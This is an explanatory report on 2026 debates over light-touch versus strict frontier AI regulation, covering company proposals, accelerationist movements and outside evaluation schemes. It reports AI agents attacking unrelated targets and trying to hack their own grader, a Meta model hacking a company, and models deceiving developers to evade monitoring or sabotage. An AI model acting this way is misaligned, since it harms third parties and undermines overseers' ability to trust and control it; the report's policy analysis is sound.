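# Light-touch versus strict AI regulation: what frontier AI developers argue and how their positions have changed

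## The frontier developers and what they disagree about

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of American companies do this, and in 2026 their leaders argued openly about how far governments should control it. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published the essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He called for spreading superintelligence (AI with greater cognitive abilities than people have) as widely as possible and warned against leaving it to a few institutions. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable and let outside evaluators check their work.

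Amodei and Zuckerberg both expect large benefits from AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Zuckerberg predicts faster economic growth and, over time, more jobs. They disagree about how fast to move and who should decide when a model is safe enough.

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of five developers and judged that the most consequential disagreement is whether to slow or stop frontier development. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous release. Google would have developers certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises. OpenAI wants more government testing but leaves open whether the testers could stop anything. Microsoft proposed a licensing scheme, and Meta rejects review before release. The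 comparison is a bit uneven because Microsoft's entry dates from 2023 and Meta's comes from Zuckerberg's essay alone.

### The companies and who speaks for them

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for nearly all their income. Anthropic sells subscriptions to its Claude models and charges businesses and programmers by usage. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and its underlying models in much the same way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, speak for it. Both companies need large amounts of outside capital. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned public offering, which laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation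 of about $1.4 trillion, and had put off its own public offering.

These sums make the companies' motives hard to judge. Investors who put in this much expect better models soon, so a chief executive who asks for a slowdown risks costing the company money. But a market leader may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made that accusation against Amodei's latest plan, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*.

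Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of older businesses. Google earns most of its money from advertising and sells its Gemini models through subscriptions and its cloud computing service. Sundar Pichai is its chief executive. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, and is now the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Microsoft rents out computing power and builds AI assistants into its office software. Satya Nadella is its chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president, usually speaks for the company on law and policy. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, told an interviewer around the start of December that "there is no path forward without regulation".

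Facebook and Instagram brought in most of Meta's $59.36 billion in advertising revenue in one quarter. PPC Land noted in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* that the essay contains the phrase "balance of power" 23 times. Zuckerberg also promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, which fits both the argument for wide access and the business of a company that earns more when more people use its products.

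Elon Musk's AI company, which sells access to a chatbot called Grok, is now a division of the rocket maker SpaceX. The names xAI and SpaceXAI are both in use, and Martinez (2026) uses the second in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, is in the debate mainly as a supplier. It sells the chips that most of the others use to train and run their models, so it tends to earn more when they build more, whoever is ahead.

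### Models, weights and compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and further rounds of training shape how it follows instructions and carries out tasks. The developer then tests the model and may use it in-house before releasing it to customers.

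That gap matters for regulation because a rule about release doesn't cover a model that is never released. VandeHei and Allen wrote that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

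Developers offer most of the strongest models as hosted services, keeping the weights on their own servers while users send requests. They can then watch for abuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, so users don't have to depend on one company. But nobody can recall the model afterwards, and a user with some skill can strip out its safeguards.

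Meta was for years the best-known advocate of open release among the large American developers, releasing its Llama models from 2023 onwards. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that those models disappointed Silicon Valley and that Meta has pivoted over the past year or so, but concludes that the company still cares about openness. "Access for everyone" is therefore a different proposal from "open weights", since a company can offer a free chatbot to billions of people while keeping the weights to itself.

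Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them. Nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it exists, but the computation needed to train it is easier to estimate in advance. Some rules therefore apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its general threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ operations.

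By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them on every token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under that threshold. The measure is crude because developers get the same capability from less computation as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models that lawmakers meant to catch.

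Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Each generation then speeds up work on the next, and human researchers may have less and less time to understand what they have built. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that recursive self-improvement was the main cause. In June, he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This shows that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, but not that they can do so without people, because writing code is only part of AI research.

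In September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. In recent federal documents the phrase therefore covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83*, while the executives usually use it to mean AI that exceeds human ability.

### The dangers they have in mind

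Some of the dangers come from people who misuse a model. It might help an attacker break into computer systems, or help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether this can happen depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

Loss of control is a risk that comes from the model itself. The model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user asked for, and people can't reliably stop it. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that this risk depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

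Amodei's September essay relies heavily on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timeline is a forecast, so it is more open to doubt than the incident.

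Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg published his essay days after a Meta model hacked another company.

Concentration of power, the danger in that headline, is different because it can arise even when a model works exactly as its owners intend. The fear is that a few companies, or a government, would control something so useful that everyone else would have to accept their terms. Much of the dispute arises because remedies for one danger can worsen another. If a few closely supervised companies hold the strongest models, fewer people can misuse them, but those companies gain power. Giving everyone the models would reduce that power but let more people misuse them.

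### Who can make rules in the United States

Congress has the most power to regulate frontier AI. It can pass a statute that binds every developer in the country, create an agency to enforce it, and override state laws on the same matter (federal preemption), but it has done none of this for frontier AI. Amodei's June essay compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

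Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. A House draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would preempt state laws for three years, but a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Yet by late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned consumers' electricity costs, as News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with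 policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

The White House can move faster, but with less force. An executive order directs federal agencies and applies to private companies only through powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. The next president can also cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order soon after returning to office. Trump has opposed the executives' recent calls for oversight and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". His administration's own legislative proposal would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The White House has obtained a voluntary accord on safety practices, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Microsoft did not sign.

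The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the executive branch, tests frontier models but has no general power to forbid their release. OpenAI wants to expand CAISI into the government's central testing body.

States can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them, and some have, including California with its frontier AI law, SB 53. Because no large developer wants to give up California's customers, a law there can affect how developers behave well beyond the state. Courts act mostly after the fact, deciding who pays when a model causes harm and whether a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that the prospect of liability already gives developers a strong incentive to prevent harm.

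In early December 2026, American developers work under some state laws, voluntary national commitments and existing general law, with no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

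## What light-touch, strict, accelerationist and pro-oversight mean

Light-touch regulation lets the developer decide whether to build and release a model, and relies on voluntary commitments, disclosure or liability after harm. Strict regulation uses binding rules to let someone outside the company inspect, delay or forbid a model's training or release. A proposal can be strict in one respect and light in another, so classifying it requires answering at least seven questions, not placing it on a single scale. Most of the examples here come from the company proposals that Pielemeier and colleagues compared.

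- Is the duty voluntary or binding? A company that ignores September's White House accord breaks a promise but no law.
- Does it require disclosure, testing or permission? Anthropic's proposed 15-day deadline for reporting stolen weights is a disclosure duty. A compulsory check for bioweapons knowledge would be a testing duty. Microsoft's proposed deployment licence is prior approval, meaning that a developer needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model.
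- Who does the assessing? Google would let developers certify their own models, while Anthropic wants independent assessors, assigned at random.
- Who can stop a model? Anthropic's proposed agency could block a release, and Microsoft's "safety brakes" would let operators of critical infrastructure disengage a system that misbehaves.
- Which developers does it cover? SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.
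- Does it apply to training, internal use or release? Microsoft would license data centres for training as well as models for deployment. A rule about release alone wouldn't reach internal use.
- What liability remains? If a hacker uses a chatbot to break into a bank, the law might let the bank sue the hacker, the company that runs the chatbot or the company that trained the model.

The answers vary independently. Congress could make it a crime to release a model without publishing a safety report. That rule would be as binding as any other, but it would still let a company release a model after publishing an alarming report.

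Google's plan for self-certification is hard to classify as light-touch or strict. Established audit firms would check each developer's work every year, at first mainly to see whether the company had followed its own stated process. This outside inspection makes the plan stricter than a promise, but no official would have discretion to refuse approval.

A strict law, even one that gives inspectors sweeping powers, can fail if it doesn't cover the models that matter. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, thought SB 1047's cost thresholds protected open-source developers well enough, since they exempted all but the most powerful models. But Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, judged that the bill was too closely tailored to the technology of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, and spending on newer models was shifting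 from training them to running them.

The phrase "liability after harm" also leaves open who would be liable. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what the AI does and because users who bear the risk will want tools that keep responding to them. He partly accepts the usual objection that a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also put some liability on developers and on deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give everyone with a server a reason to secure it.

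### Speed and the state

An accelerationist believes that developing and spreading AI faster is good in itself, or safer than going slowly. Someone who is pro-oversight favours binding outside checks on frontier developers. A person can hold both views, because supporting state oversight does not require a particular view on how fast AI should develop.

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The essay's tagline is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Pacing could lead to faster progress overall because an industry that causes a disaster may lose more years to the backlash than it would have lost to caution.

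Other combinations are possible. An engineer who quits an AI company because its work is frightening wants AI development to slow down but may not call for any government action. A government that runs a crash programme to build superintelligence before its rivals wants faster development and a great deal of state control. The best-known accelerationists want faster development and distrust regulators, and they have separate arguments for each position.

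### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public launch to May 2022, when an account called Beff Jezos announced it. The account belongs to Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic. The name was partly a joke about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon said of effective altruists that the founders had decided to "troll them a bit".

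Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory, which they called a physics-first view, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. They start from the claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. In their view, living things are good at this, intelligent ones are better, and a civilisation is better still. They treat companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whichever of these organisms are most useful to civilisation. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

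Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulators on a different idea, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under this theorem, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half of a population grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The faster half makes up a growing share of the total, so the average growth rate rises, at first by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If everyone grows by 2%, the average does not change. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulation makes companies more alike and so slows the discovery of better ways to do things. They add that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and steer it with models that are far too simple.

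Even if the universe does favour civilisations that use more energy, the physical argument doesn't show that anyone ought to help. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nitrogen back.

The argument about variety is better. Central planners know less than the people they direct, and experiments turn up things that no planner would have thought of. But selection works by letting the worse variants fail. That is acceptable when a failed start-up loses its investors' money, but much less so if a single failure could be catastrophic for everyone. People who fear losing control of AI are worried about the second kind of failure, so the theorem doesn't address their concern.

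The argument for building AI faster is also independent of the argument for leaving decisions to the market. A state programme that built AI faster than the market could would meet the demand for speed but still take decisions away from the market. In the 2023 conversation, one speaker described the alternative to the market as giving "the keys to a few hall monitors". That complaint is about who decides, and it would apply at any speed.

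### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The "pmarca" in that transcript is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which he published in October 2023, takes up many of the same ideas and puts Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

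Andreessen's economic argument for accelerationism is that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argues, so only technology can sustain growth. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If that holds for AI, slowing it down mostly hurts people who don't own AI companies. Andreessen's firm invests in technology and gains from faster growth, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

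In the most quoted passage, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If AI would save lives, a delay does mean that some people die who would have lived. But his claim about "any" deceleration is true only if no delay ever prevents more deaths than it causes.

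Suppose, for illustration, that AI will save a million lives a year once it arrives, so a one-month delay means about 83,000 more deaths. Suppose also that a rushed release might cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 83,000 ÷ 100 million, or roughly one in 1,200. Nobody knows whether a month of extra testing would do that. If it would achieve nothing, Andreessen is right about that month. His claim is a useful reminder that people can die because of delays too, but it can't rule out every delay in advance, and "murder" is the wrong word for an honest mistake about which course is safer.

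404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* equates slowing AI with regulating it in its headline, but the passage it quotes is about deceleration and doesn't mention regulation. A rule that made companies liable for break-ins might not slow AI at all, and a company could slow down without any rule.

Andreessen makes the same connection elsewhere. He calls the manifesto "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but its list of enemies includes statism, central planning and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Andreessen blames that principle for holding back civilian nuclear power. The list also includes regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. He isn't against the state in general, though. He wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and sees no conflict between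 profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people.

The firm still promotes these ideas. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the two men answer listeners' questions about the essay. Its more recent podcasts include "The Case Against an AI Pause".

### Defensive acceleration

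In *My techno-optimism*, published a month after the manifesto, Buterin (2023) agrees with much of it. He thinks technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay would be extremely harmful. He points to life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that the drops during both world wars look small on a chart. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't find the right direction by itself. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) comments in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's position isn't simply "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

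Buterin advocates defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include cheap air filters, vaccines that anyone can manufacture and more secure computers. In his view, the defensive and democratic aims support each other, because people who can protect themselves from a virus or a hacker have less need of a powerful protector.

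His 2025 essay explains each part of d/acc by describing what goes wrong without it. Without the emphasis on defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised version of e/acc, in which attackers may keep gaining the advantage until somebody seizes power by promising protection. Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the danger. Without acceleration, society gives up the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

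The critics he took most seriously came from AI safety. They told him that his plan would work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away, which is too little time to rebuild the world's defences. The word "defensive" is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because an AI system that finds flaws in software can help a company fix them or help a thief exploit them.

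Although his slogan includes the word "acceleration", Buterin replied that he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years if liability turned out to be too weak. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorise either all the machines or none, so no country or company could exempt itself. He would leave consumer hardware alone. This power is stricter than one to block a single company's release because it would stop nearly everyone at once.

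In spring 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. The summary accompanying a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* defines e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible and d/acc as accelerating more carefully. E/acc and d/acc differ mainly in which technologies they would speed up, but this summary makes d/acc sound like a slower e/acc. The listing for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), a repeat of the same debate, describes the dispute better, as one over whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who benefits from open source and decentralisation.

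Buterin now seems at least as worried about concentrated power as about the speed of AI development. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists the remedies in his latest essay as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. That makes him accelerationist about some technologies and pro-oversight about the most dangerous AI, so he doesn't fit on either side of "accelerationist versus pro-oversight".

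### Four hard cases

A developer that wants every company to slow down but names nobody to enforce it is the opposite of accelerationist on speed. Its position is still light-touch rather than pro-oversight, because each company would decide for itself whether to comply. Buterin's remark about cheating applies here, since the company that quietly carries on gains the most. OpenAI's plan to expand CAISI similarly leaves unclear who could halt a release.

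"Pro-oversight" describes the rules a developer favours, not its conduct, so a developer that asks for binding rules while building as fast as its rivals still qualifies. The two can be consistent, just as a fisherman can want a quota for the whole fleet and still fish hard until there is one, although his fishing adds to the depletion the quota is meant to prevent.

The blogger Scott Alexander and Buterin disagreed about a version of this case in November. Some critics of AI companies want worried employees to quit and warn the public, a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety race to build up a lead, pause shortly before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the lead to make their model safe. Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people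 who openly want to dominate the world with AI have in practice the same plan, since both groups believe they are the good guys and conclude that they must get there first.

Buterin is right that outsiders today see a company going as fast as it can in both cases, but the intentions differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagrees with Alexander but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. Nobody can check a private intention to stop later, but outsiders could check whether a company follows a binding rule, and they can check steps it takes before any law exists. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Anthropic has taken some such steps, which Amodei set out in November alongside a five-part plan for legislation. Being able to check these steps doesn't show whether they slow the company down enough to matter.

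A company that wants everyone to have powerful AI and opposes review before release, as Meta does, is accelerationist and light-touch, even if it supplies the AI through a service it controls. Meta's offer to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training doesn't change that, because the government could examine the models but not block their release. The labels describe a company's views on speed and the state's role, but not its own power to change the service, raise its price or cut someone off. Andreessen could welcome such a service as cheap technology for everyone. It would fall short of Buterin's standard, since its users would depend on a single provider.

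Governments can be just as hard to classify. A government might refuse to make safety rules for AI but insist on deciding how its armed forces may use a company's model, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its safety policy would be light-touch, because developers could release what they like. It would also claim a great deal of power over them, but not to check whether their models are safe, so "pro-oversight" wouldn't fit. Accelerationists could support or oppose this, because the manifesto calls for a strong American military while the founders of e/acc distrust control from the top. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own, so even a country that regulates every AI company strictly could leave its military out.

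## Government approval, certification and outside testing

Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published plans for outsiders to check the most powerful models. The Trump administration was still publicly arguing against AI regulation, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fear of cyberattacks had already led officials to improvise regulation twice that summer. They restricted or delayed access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

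Axios compared each plan to an existing body. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. For Altman, the comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. All three accept outside testing but disagree about what a tester could do after a bad result.

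### Anthropic's agency

Amodei argued in June that disclosure laws were the right choice in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law, he argued, might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the risks have now arrived, citing mainly Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He wants testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

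Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above this compute threshold but below the one in Biden's order. The financial conditions exempt small companies, including any that find a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic says that the computation needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

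Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report on the models they offer to customers and on any substantially riskier ones they use in-house. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review of its conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it.

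A company that picks its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Pielemeier and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a feature of Anthropic's plan, but Anthropic says only that government agencies "could" rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. If agencies didn't do this, companies would still pick their own evaluators.

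The 15-day deadline for reporting stolen weights also applies to other serious incidents. These include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. That is soon enough for regulators to learn from an accident but slow for a theft, since a thief could copy the weights many times before the government heard about it.

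The power to block a model is the least settled part of the plan. Anthropic firmly recommends fines for companies that skip evaluations or fail to report incidents, but it offers the blocking power as a set of options and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter. In the version it describes most fully, an agency would look for four violations:

- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
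- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

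Amodei worries that a government might use such a power to favour its friends, so Anthropic suggests several limits. The agency might have to sue and let a judge decide. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would make political abuse harder, but if a competent, independent evaluator with enough time and access still missed a danger, the agency would have no grounds to step in.

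As drafted, the framework doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The power Anthropic describes is closer to halting a model's use than to approving its release. The developer publishes its test results when it releases a model, the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, and the agency looks for violations. A dangerous model could therefore reach customers before anyone outside the company noticed the danger.

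Aviation is an attractive comparison because flying is tightly regulated and very safe. Sacks mocked the comparison by saying Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) countered in August that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei replied to his critics that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

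The comparison with aviation has weaknesses that Sacks didn't mention in his joke. Aviation engineers understand how wings and engines fail, and regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and Anthropic's standard is only that the risk must not be "significant". Aircraft designs also stay much the same for years, while developers change their models every few months. Unlike a parked airliner, a model with internet access can do damage before its developer releases it.

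Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. A developer could similarly switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody could switch off every copy of a model with open weights.

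Amodei restated his case in November as five principles for legislation. Three of them concern outside checks: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company. The other two would limit the speed of development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought the new Democratic Congress could pass a bill despite an unenthusiastic White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

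### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer should have a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like that of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether both its training methods and its finished models are sound. If a training program accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, someone who tests only the finished model may see nothing wrong, while an evaluator who can inspect the training is more likely to catch the error.

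Earlier reviewers had to rely more on what a company gave them. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. That is a lot of access by industry standards, but reviewers working this way still have to know what to ask for. An evaluator who sits with the engineers may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

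Anthropic committed in September to working with embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals, and had begun doing so by the end of November. The White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators then try to prove or disprove. If a company claimed that its monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage, for example, evaluators could stage 200 attempts and count how many it caught.

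Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The bank can't legally make them leave, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Evaluators invited by an AI company have no such legal backing, which is a good reason to put the arrangement into law, as Amodei now proposes.

Having legal powers doesn't guarantee that supervisors will use them, though. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Embedded evaluators could fail in the same way if they find a serious problem the week before a launch and nobody has the authority or the nerve to delay it.

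### Google's paper and Hassabis's plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded, government-supervised body called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google argues that such a body could work faster than a government agency and pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who understand the technology. Any company that had built a frontier model would become a member. The initial threshold for a frontier model would be 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, until experts could replace it with a measure of capability.

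Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk and what it would do at each level. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An outside auditor would check this each year, working from a predefined set of documents. The developer could correct problems, or offer a plan to correct them, before the auditor finalised the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence.

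It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Google doesn't specify what the FARO could do to a company that failed an audit, and doesn't explicitly give the FARO the power to stop a release.

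An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own process can also miss the danger altogether. Imagine that a framework allows release if a model answers fewer than 60% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. The model scores 55%, the company releases it, and the auditor confirms that everyone followed the rules. The auditor hasn't asked whether 60% was a safe limit, whether the questions were any good, or whether the model might do something the framework never mentions. A weaker framework would also make the audit easier to pass.

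Google replies, fairly, that auditors can't check compliance with standards that don't exist yet. It wants them to start with procedure and move on to substance once the FARO has agreed on benchmarks. It argues for confidentiality on the grounds that a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers and expose trade secrets. Anthropic would instead let companies redact sensitive passages and have the evaluator publish a verdict, including whether the redactions were justified.

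Google's paper also covers fewer dangers. Its proposed capability standard would measure how much a model can help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out loss of control, which Anthropic and OpenAI both include. Tech Policy Press objected that by separating a small class of frontier risks from everything else, Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems.

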